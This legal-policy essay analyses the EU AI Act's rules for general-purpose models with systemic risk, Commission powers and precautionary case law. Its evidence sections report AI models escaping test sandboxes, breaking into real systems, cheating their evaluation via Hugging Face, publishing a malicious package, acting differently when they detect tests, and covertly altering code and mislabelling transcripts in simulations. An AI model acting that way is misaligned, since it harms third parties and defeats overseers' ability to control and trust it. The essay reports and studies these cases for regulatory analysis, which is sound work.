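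Article 51 determines which models count as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They are models with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Engineers often estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), and then by six:

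- 400 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens × 6 = 3.6 × 10²⁵, above the threshold
- 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens × 6 = 6.3 × 10²⁴, below it

About 25 models had passed the threshold by 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025). A provider whose model passes it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

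The category therefore depends mainly on what a model can do rather than on how likely it is to cause harm. The titanium dioxide classification similarly identified a hazard without estimating the risk.

### What providers must do without being asked

Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties, the first two of which RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* quotes in full:

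- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

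The second duty covers *possible* risks, so a provider must look for and reduce them before the Commission has shown that anything is wrong. The act makes the provider do the first risk assessment, much as pesticide law makes the applicant supply the safety studies.

### The Commission's four powers

The Commission exercises its powers over models through the AI Office, its department for supervising the providers of general-purpose AI. More onerous demands must meet stricter conditions, with one apparent exception.

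Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the deadline and the possible fines, but it does not need to suspect a breach or a danger.

**Evaluation.** The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when it has too little information to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. The words "in particular" suggest the AI Office can also investigate without an alert. According to Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the European Artificial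 Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

This power helps the Commission obtain evidence, but it also makes it harder for the Commission to excuse gaps in that evidence. In Pfizer, the court required an assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed. A regulator that could have tested a model for months and chose not to would struggle to show that it had met that standard.

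**Measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". It may ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign providers;
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
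- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The first item does not include Article 55, which requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to mitigate that risk. The Commission therefore needs an evaluation before it can request a specific mitigation under Article 93.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. If the provider offers commitments to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The 2026 amendments created a similar procedure for certain AI systems (the products built on models) and expressly allow the AI Office to reopen a case if the facts change materially. Article 93 has no such clause. The Commission could probably still act on a new evaluation, but it would be wise to include a review date in the commitments.

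**Fines.** ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the act or refused information, access or a requested measure. The Commission would therefore not have to carry out an evaluation before fining a provider that had neglected its duty to mitigate under Article 55, but it would need other evidence of the breach.

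### How "serious and substantiated concern" compares with the case law

The courts require at least that scientific data adequately support the existence of a risk, even if they do not prove it. "Substantiated" in Article 93 means much the same. A "concern" is also less than a finding that harm is likely, so Article 93 sets a lower threshold than the rule in Fidenato, under which it had to be evident that a genetically modified product was likely to pose a serious risk.

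The word "serious" may add something. It describes the concern, and the text allows a concern to be serious either because the evidence is strong or because the possible harm is very grave. The Commission will probably favour the second reading, since it would cover a small but well-supported chance of catastrophe. A provider will argue that the evidence itself must be strong.

Article 93 sets a stricter procedural requirement than the case law. In Alpharma, the institutions could rely on what scientists knew about other antibiotics, although their own advisers had never examined bacitracin zinc. Suppose tests show that one company's model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and a rival's model has similar general abilities. The Commission might act against both under Alpharma's approach, but Article 93 would require it to evaluate the rival's model first. The evaluators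 could presumably consider the first company's results too.

The threshold for requesting mitigation is somewhat higher than the courts' minimum, more because the Act requires an evaluation than because it requires stronger evidence.

The act does not repeat this condition for restrictions, withdrawals and recalls. Read literally, it lets the Commission take a model off the market on less evidence than it needs to request a better safeguard. This has two sensible explanations. Withdrawal may be a response to breaches unrelated to systemic risk, such as a persistent refusal to supply documents. Or the legislature may have wanted to let the Commission act in an emergency, without time for an evaluation. A dangerous model could spread faster than British beef, whose export the Commission banned a week after the new evidence appeared.

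Even so, the Commission could not use this power to avoid the evidence requirement altogether, because the courts' bar on purely hypothetical risks would still apply. A withdrawal must also be necessary, and the Commission could hardly show this without examining the available mitigations. It should therefore evaluate the model before withdrawing it on grounds of systemic risk, unless the case is urgent.

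### A principle that the act does not mention

The act never mentions the precautionary principle. The 2026 amendments contain the phrase "precautionary measure", but only in a rule about seeking a judge's authorisation before an inspection.

The AI Act's legal basis does not directly supply the precautionary principle either. The EU adopted the act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works better. The Treaty names the precautionary principle only in its article on the environment. A provider could therefore argue that a law adopted to improve the internal market leaves no room for precaution.

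That argument is weak. Article 114 requires the Commission's proposals on health and safety to start from a high level of protection and to consider new scientific facts. In its tobacco cases, the Court of Justice accepted that public health can be a decisive factor in a measure that genuinely serves the internal market. Under Artegodan, precaution applies as a general principle even where the legislation does not mention it.

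The AI Act's internal-market basis still matters because of the aims that come with it. The 2026 amendments restate these aims, which include promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, supporting innovation, and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission therefore cannot treat the loss of a useful model as a loss only to the company.

A general principle can guide the interpretation of ambiguous wording. "Substantiated" could mean that testers have demonstrated a dangerous capability beyond dispute, or that they have solid but incomplete evidence of it. The precautionary principle supports the second meaning. But it cannot remove a condition that the legislature wrote into the act. The Court of Justice applied this limit to emergency measures on genetically modified food in Fidenato, and the same reasoning would prevent the Commission from requesting mitigation without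 the evaluation.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, partly addresses this. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other developers signed it that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

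The preamble to the Safety and Security chapter contains both principles that govern the older cases. Under the recital on proportionality, the depth of a provider's assessment, and especially the detail of its documentation, should match the systemic risk. The recital on the precautionary principle gives it an important role where missing or poor scientific data prevent a complete assessment. Under the same recital, providers should consider how quickly people are adopting models and where research is heading when they identify risks. They can therefore extrapolate from present trends, which differs from conjecture as long as data support those trends.

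The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, for example from a model that makes such weapons easier to build;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks that a model makes possible or easier;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

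For each of the four, the provider defines measurable tiers of risk, usually in terms of capabilities. One tier might cover models that provide a novice with no more information about pathogens than a textbook does, and the next might cover models that can correct the novice's laboratory mistakes. The provider decides which tiers are acceptable, justifies its choice and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must take further measures before proceeding, which may mean delaying or withdrawing the model.

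This is in tension with *Pfizer*, where the court left the acceptable level of risk to political institutions because they answer to the public. Under the Code, companies set the level first, although they profit from releasing the model and other people bear much of the risk. But the company's threshold does not bind the Commission, which can find the justification inadequate. The European Union described such codes in 2026 as having "limited legal effect" and said they give no presumption of conformity. Article 55 requires providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

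But the Commission would be in a weak position if it objected to a company's threshold without having one of its own. The company would point out that it had followed a code the Commission had assessed as adequate, and would ask what level of risk would have been low enough. A court would also need to know that level to judge whether a milder mitigation would work equally well.

### Two criticisms of the act's idea of risk

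Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, thinks this delegation follows from the concept of systemic risk. Carey argues that the act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. The act defines high-impact capabilities by what the best models can do at the time, so the definition changes whenever they improve. The computing threshold is a fixed number, but it is based on past models and may miss a smaller, dangerous one. Neither specifies which harms a provider must prevent. That is left to the Code, which providers helped to draft, and Carey expects providers to prefer risks that engineers can measure. In the drafts Carey examined, risks to fundamental rights had already moved to a secondary list.

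The best reply is that precautionary law has always used open terms. The EU courts have never put a number on the acceptable level of risk, and they upheld limits on the fuel additive MMT even though nobody could calculate the right limit. A fixed list of AI dangers would soon be out of date. The law can still give providers some certainty through procedural rules that set out when the Commission may intervene, what it must show first and how a provider can challenge the intervention.

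That reply addresses the complaint about vague definitions better than the one about delegation. Pesticide law leaves the decision on an open term to an authority, but the Code lets the company decide first. Carey does not conclude that general-purpose AI should go unregulated. The criticism is a good reason for the Commission to publish its own view of acceptable risk, even a rough one.

Carey also complains that the act imposes many duties on the providers of models but few on the products built from them, where much of the harm would occur. The 2026 amendments partly address this by letting the AI Office supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, including by inspecting premises and imposing daily penalties. But the amendments added few duties for such systems, so the gap remains for products that the act does not class as high-risk.

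Ebers, whose work Carey draws on, makes the other criticism, arguing that important parts of the act are not truly risk-based. In Ebers's view, a risk-based law should rely on evidence, weigh benefits against risks and adjust its burdens to the danger. By this standard, the rules for general-purpose models fail because systemic risk concerns effects on the market or on society, not the probability of a particular harm. The computing threshold was a political compromise, and a model below it can be as risky as one above it. Ebers would keep the act, but thinks the Commission should use its powers to revise the threshold and should consider benefits when applying the rules.

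Computing power is a crude measure of danger, as Ebers argues, but the threshold determines only which providers must investigate their models. Exceeding it does not establish that a model is dangerous or allow the Commission to request a particular mitigation. An imprecise trigger is easier to justify when its first consequence is an assessment, though assessments cost money. The act also defines risk, and therefore systemic risk, partly by probability. Article 56 requires the Code's measures to be proportionate and to consider the severity and probability of systemic risks.

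A more serious problem is that Article 93 does not require the Commission to consider what users would lose if a provider restricted its model. The proportionality principle does, because under it the Commission must compare a measure's disadvantages with its aim. An official who followed only the act's checklist could repeat the mistake that lost the Commission most of the fipronil case, where it had never compared the effects of acting and not acting.

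### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties under Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

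The responsible unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission cannot request mitigation under Article 93 without an evaluation, so having few staff to evaluate models limits how many providers it can legally make such requests to. Outside experts can help, and the 2026 amendments require the AI Office to receive adequate resources, although this is subject to the EU's budget procedure.

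The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected providers to have checked whether their models fell under the rules, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, had found the office very cooperative before enforcement began. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

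No formal evaluation, request for measures or fine against a model provider appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the condition in Article 93 remains untested.

### How a provider can fight back

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules, which normally include at least ten working days to comment on a proposed measure before the Commission decides. The Commission can shorten or skip this comment period if the matter is too urgent to wait. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond.

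Afterwards, the provider normally has two months to ask the General Court to annul the decision. The provider would have standing because the decision is addressed to it. The Commission might argue that the court can't review the decision because Article 93 uses only the word "request", and the Court of Justice has refused to review some of the Commission's statements about British beef because they had no legal effect. But a provider that ignores a request for measures risks a fine, so the judges would probably treat the request as binding and hear the case.

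A provider should probably not ignore the request and wait for the fine before suing. By then, the time limit for challenging the request may have expired, and the court could refuse to consider whether the request was lawful. France made a similar mistake when it refused to admit British beef and raised its objections only after the Commission had sued.

How closely the judges review a decision depends on what the provider challenges. They would probably review a finding that a model poses a systemic risk only for manifest errors of assessment, gaps in the evaluation and procedural failures. But Article 101 gives them unlimited jurisdiction over the size of a fine, so they can set a different amount from the Commission's, even a higher one.

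Suing does not suspend the measure. A provider that wants to keep its model on the market during the case has to ask the court for an interim order. It must show that it has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The judge then weighs that harm against the danger of delaying the measure. Pfizer and the United Kingdom both failed to obtain such an order.

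## Whether the evidence on catastrophic AI hazards would be enough

If the Commission asks a provider to mitigate a systemic risk, the provider will probably challenge the evidence first. Under Pfizer, scientific data must adequately support the existence of the risk, and under Article 93 an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern. Companies, governments and outside researchers published much relevant evidence in 2025 and 2026, but its quality varies by hazard. Attackers have already used AI to break into computers. The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests, and the evidence for the gravest scenarios in which people lose control of a model is still partly theoretical.

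### Large-scale cyberattacks

In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack orchestrated mostly by AI (Smith 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

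Tests show what the strongest models can do without their usual safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Stan reports that they then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. Nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

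In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth case. In all four, the company's testing partner had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of ready-made code for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

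The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar experience with the same model, although AISI had enabled internet access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

This resembles the evidence in the beef case, where people had already fallen ill and the authorities did not know how many more would follow. A provider could hardly call the risk purely hypothetical, but it could argue that these tests measured a hazard rather than a risk, because the models ran without the safeguards that released products have. Anthropic found that the filters on its generally released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents. To show that a released model is dangerous, the Commission would need evidence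 that attackers can get past such filters or steal the model. It would not need that evidence to act on the testing itself, because Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development.

The provider could also point out that none of these attacks was a catastrophe. Shutting down hospitals or power grids in several countries would be far worse than stealing a database. Predicting such an attack means extrapolating from a known mechanism, which EU courts have allowed. Linking the general rise in attacks to a particular company is harder, because the National Cyber Security Centre said that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The evaluation that Article 93 requires would help, since it has to examine the provider's own model.

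### Biological and chemical weapons

No public evidence shows that anyone has built a mass-casualty weapon with an AI model's help. Anthropic's September report on misuse covers biological misuse as one of seven kinds of harm, but a disrupted attempt shows only what someone wanted to do, not whether it would have worked. Most of the other evidence comes from tests.

In 2025 the *Virology Capabilities Test* tested expert virologists and AI models on practical laboratory problems. The experts correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. In May that year Anthropic reported a small trial in which people without specialist training planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for those using only the internet. The company released the model with stricter safeguards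 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a larger experiment that found much less benefit from AI. In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory work similar to what someone would need to make a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial used models from the middle of 2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026. It does show that a model's good written answers may not lead to success in the laboratory.

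There is also evidence that safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. The blog analysis *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that after Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers (the filters that detect dangerous requests), it raised its past risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon, though only to "low" at most. This helps connect hazard with risk, because a capable model is more dangerous if its filters do not work.

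The virginiamycin case is the closest comparison. Researchers had found resistance on farms and in hospitals but could not prove that it passed from one to the other. For weapons, they have evidence that AI models contain a great deal of information about dangerous biology. There is also evidence from past attacks of the harm and of people willing to cause it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo underground in 1995, after failing in its attempts to use biological weapons. Researchers have not proved that a model would enable someone to succeed who would otherwise fail.

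The Commission could probably meet the Pfizer standard without that proof if its own evaluation found that a model gave novices substantial practical help. But it would have to address the laboratory trial's weak results, because under the titanium dioxide judgment an authority cannot ignore a relevant factor it knows about. The Commission might reply that newer models are more capable, or that the trial was too small to detect an effect that would matter for so severe a harm. Both replies are reasonable, but neither proves that there is an effect.

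### Loss of control

A model has already exceeded the limits that people had set and then been stopped. A model might also reach a point where nobody could stop it or undo what it had done.

Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. It changed its view after re-running Mythos 5 from different points in the record with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. It admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended.

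The same assessment also contains contrary evidence. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its surroundings as real, although it usually continued when the researchers repeated the experiment. No model in the four cases hid what it had done, coordinated with other models or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

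Researchers have seen more deliberate deception in artificial settings. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

For the gravest AI hazards, authorities would depend mainly on expert judgement. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to cause a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 called unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely". It also acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company thinks, and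 that dangerous traits might change suddenly as models grow.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

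A low rating would not prevent the Commission from acting. In 1998 the Commission's scientific committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the court still upheld the virginiamycin ban. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic strengthens the case for precaution. If a model is safe mostly because it cannot do much damage, that protection weakens with each more capable successor.

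But the evidence for a permanent loss of control is thinner than the evidence on virginiamycin was. Researchers can document the early steps, in which models ignore limits and occasionally deceive people in simulations. Nobody has seen a model evade human control for long, let alone irreversibly. A court would probably accept the 2026 incidents as support for mitigations aimed at what models have already done, such as breaking out of test environments. If the Commission defended a measure only by pointing to the risk of human extinction, the judges might well call that risk conjecture, even though the act's preamble lists problems of human control.

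### Why AI evidence is harder to use

AI models change so fast that an evaluation may be out of date by the time a court reads it. When Anthropic recreated one type of misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A measure based on the older figure could look excessive for the newer models, and a reassuring result for one model may not apply to the next. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. One cause is that the best models do so well on existing tests that the scores no longer separate them.

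Some of the worst hazards would come from models that do not exist yet. The earlier cases did not raise this problem, because virginiamycin and fenarimol were already on sale when authorities restricted them. The Commission could use present trends to argue that a provider should prepare for its next model, and the Code of Practice allows such extrapolation. But the Commission cannot evaluate a model that nobody has built, so it could not yet meet Article 93's condition for requesting a specific mitigation for it.

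A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so good results may not predict its behaviour in real use. Bad results are open to doubt for the same reason. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A provider could argue that such a test reveals little about how the models would behave in real use.

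The AI Office's evaluators should therefore explain in writing whether a model appeared to detect that it was being tested and why the results still matter, to avoid the kind of gap in their file that led to the annulment of the titanium dioxide classification. They could compare the model's behaviour in the test with records of its ordinary use. Anthropic's incidents are useful evidence partly because they involved real systems, so nobody can dismiss the damage as an artefact of the test.

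The regulated company also holds much of the evidence. Danish scientists could study resistant bacteria without Pfizer's permission, but outsiders usually need a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model or read its internal records. METR had unusually deep access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a speedup that could bring more dangerous models sooner. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

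In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers who cannot see the redacted evidence have to take much of this on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, objects to this kind of reliance. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and thinks outside scientists should be able to examine the evidence and reach their own conclusions.

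The Commission is better placed than METR to obtain evidence because it can demand information and fine a provider that refuses. It would be unwise to rely on METR's published conclusions alone. METR's October review on misalignment was based solely on Anthropic's own internal report, so the Commission would be wrong to count the two documents as independent sources. It made a similar mistake with the Polish assessment of mancozeb.

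### Whether precaution suits AI at all

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the fullest argument for acting without conclusive evidence, and bases it on international law. The paper accepts that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of human extinction from AI, and that most experts who warn of it do not call it highly likely. But it says experts generally agree that the probability is not zero and that the harm would be immense and irreversible, so waiting for certainty could mean acting too late. It treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and combines it with the human right to life to conclude that states have a duty to regulate.

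The argument about timing is strong, and the court in Pfizer reasoned in much the same way. Other parts would fail in the EU courts, because a probability above zero is not enough and EU law usually permits precaution without requiring it. Druzin and colleagues also say that the AI Act does not directly confront the risk of extinction. The act does not mention extinction, but the Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess loss of control.

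Their survey evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey believed AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or more. But the survey, which was of researchers in language technology, asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible. The 10% figure appears to come from another survey. Opinion polls can show that experts take a danger seriously, but a court would want to know what data the experts based their opinions on.

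The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, took the opposite view in September 2024. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* argues that the principle lacks a sound logical foundation and can distort priorities, protect favoured industries and stifle innovation. More specifically, it objects that risk-management rules designed for older "big data" systems do not suit generative models such as ChatGPT, and it recommends regulating particular applications instead.

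A rule for medical software can be much more precise than a rule for a general-purpose model, which has so many uses that its developer cannot list every harm in advance. But the incidents of 2026 are a serious problem for the view that only applications should be regulated. The models attacked real companies while their developers were still testing them, before anyone had put them into a product, so a regulator of applications would have had nothing to inspect. The paper's objection that precaution has no logical limit applies better to the strong principle that Sunstein attacked than to the EU version, which excludes purely hypothetical risks.

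In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to guide policy. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may develop powerful models, because restrictions could concentrate AI in a few companies and create new dangers. EU law does not require a reliable probability before an authority acts, so their criticism would not defeat a measure at this stage. The criticism has more force against drastic measures, whose harm may be more certain than their benefit.

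### Measuring probability and severity

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows how much a risk estimate depends on choices that may look technical. It mainly covers how the act classifies AI systems, but the same definition of risk applies to general-purpose models.

An assessor must first decide which event to count. Suppose a model gives dangerously useful help in one conversation out of every billion and holds 500 million conversations a year. The probability for a single conversation is tiny, but the probability that it happens at least once in the year is about 39%:

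1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^500,000,000 ≈ 0.39

A provider could truthfully report the first number and a regulator the second. Most people who received such help would not manage to build a weapon, so neither number is the probability of a catastrophe. The example also assumes that each conversation carries the same independent risk.

The method matters even more for events that have never happened. An assessor who counts only past events may put the probability at zero, while one who updates a prior estimate will not. Even under the first approach, a record with no events sets only an upper limit on the probability. If evaluators run 300 independent tests and see no dangerous act, the true rate could still be about 1%, since a rate that high would produce a clean record roughly one time in twenty. That limit may be low enough for spelling mistakes, but it is far too high for a harm that should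 not happen even once in a million uses.

Gasiola and colleagues warn that this freedom invites "risk hacking", in which a provider picks the interpretation that makes its product look safest. A company that treats unobserved harm as impossible even has a reason to collect less data. They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations. The Commission could ask for cautious and optimistic estimates of the chance of harm per conversation and per year. It would still have to decide which risk to accept, but it could see when a provider had chosen a favourable estimate.

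Severity is hard to measure for a different reason. Assessors can count deaths or euros, but it makes little sense to put a price on the loss of free expression or democracy. The paper suggests ranking harms by severity when they can't be sensibly quantified. A ranking would be enough for many decisions, but it cannot show how much worse one harm is than another. This would matter a great deal if the Commission had to weigh a rare disaster against the certain loss of a useful model.

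The paper favours a *severity-first* approach to combining severity and probability. The regulator first identifies the potentially gravest harms, then spends its limited resources on estimating their probability. It also weighs a system's benefits and the costs of regulation. The paper supports this order by citing the act's list of prohibited practices, such as most live facial recognition by police in public places, which the act bans regardless of how likely the harm is.

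The example does not fully support the conclusion. Police who scan every face in a square certainly intrude on people's privacy, so the legislature did not have to deal with a severe but improbable harm. The approach would still suit a small AI Office well when it decides what to evaluate, because it would lead the office to study biological weapons before minor but common errors. But it could not replace the evidence that Pfizer requires, because putting severity first helps an evaluator choose which hazards to study without providing evidence about them.

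### Who could give independent advice

The AI Act's scientific panel is the obvious source of the expert advice that Pfizer requires. Article 68 requires the Commission to choose members who have up-to-date expertise and are independent of AI providers. Members must not take instructions from anyone and must publish declarations of their interests. These rules match the court's standards of excellence, independence and transparency fairly closely. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider when the panel needs it for its work.

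The AI Office's evaluators may know a model better, especially after months of testing. But they work for the Commission, which also decides what risk is acceptable, so a provider could argue that the Commission was judging its own evidence. The Commission could reduce this problem by asking independent experts to carry out or review the evaluation, as Article 92 allows, and by keeping their findings separate from its decision on how to respond.

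Outside bodies could supply further evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that one team can examine several rivals. However, all four companies had agreed to take part. In the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it redacted nothing. An EU evaluation should not depend on such permission. The Commission would also have to assess for itself any report it used, just as it could not simply adopt Denmark's file on virginiamycin.

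Experts on the panel are likely to disagree, particularly about loss of control, but this need not prevent the Commission from acting. In the beef case, the judges cited one committee member's doubts about whether muscle meat was safe, although the committee had not proposed an export ban. A reasoned minority opinion could similarly help to show that scientific uncertainty remains. An unexplained assertion that a model is dangerous would carry little weight, just as SCAN's one unexplained sentence about the rat study did not count as an opinion.

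If most of the panel found a concern unsupported, the Commission would have to answer their reasons at the same scientific level. A preference for caution would not be enough. Its task would be easier if the members agreed on the evidence and differed only over whether, say, a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster was tolerable. The Commission decides what risk is tolerable, so the panel would help it most by keeping that question separate from the evidence and publishing the range of its members' estimates instead of negotiating a single figure.

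## Which AI mitigations would survive a proportionality challenge

Even when the Commission has enough evidence of a systemic risk, a provider can argue that the measures the Commission has requested are disproportionate. No EU court has yet decided such a case about an AI model, so any forecast has to rely on cases about food, pesticides and fuel.

The Commission could ask for more evaluation, stronger safeguards and security, a staged or delayed release, or withdrawal from the EU market. So far it has mostly asked questions. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged it to go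 further if necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to market removal and fines.

Article 93 does not make the Commission try these measures in order, though the necessity test has a similar effect.

### An invented pathogen case

Suppose a provider sells a new model to a few hundred businesses and plans to release it to the public worldwide. The AI Office finds that novices using the model score 40% on questions about making and handling viruses, against 10% for novices with only the internet. This gap is similar to one measured in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where novices with language models scored about 41% on a test about human pathogens and those without them scored about 10%. However, the laboratory trial with 153 novices showed that good written answers may not lead to success in the lab.

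The Commission asks five independent experts to estimate the yearly chance that the model, once publicly released, enables an attack that would otherwise have failed. Three say about 1 in 100,000 and two say about 1 in 1,000. All five expect such an attack to kill around 100,000 people. The expected loss is therefore one death a year on the lower estimate and 100 on the higher. The Commission has announced that it will accept a yearly chance of up to 1 in 20,000 for an attack of this size.

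It considers four measures:

| Measure | Cost to the provider | Share of the risk removed | Yearly chance left, on the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | €3 million | None directly | 1 in 1,000 |
| Stronger filters and security | €10 million a year, with a one-month delay | 80–95% | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000 |
| Staged access for six months | €30 million on top of the filters | 95–99%, including the filters | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
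| Withdrawal from the EU market | €400 million a year | 50–75% | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 |

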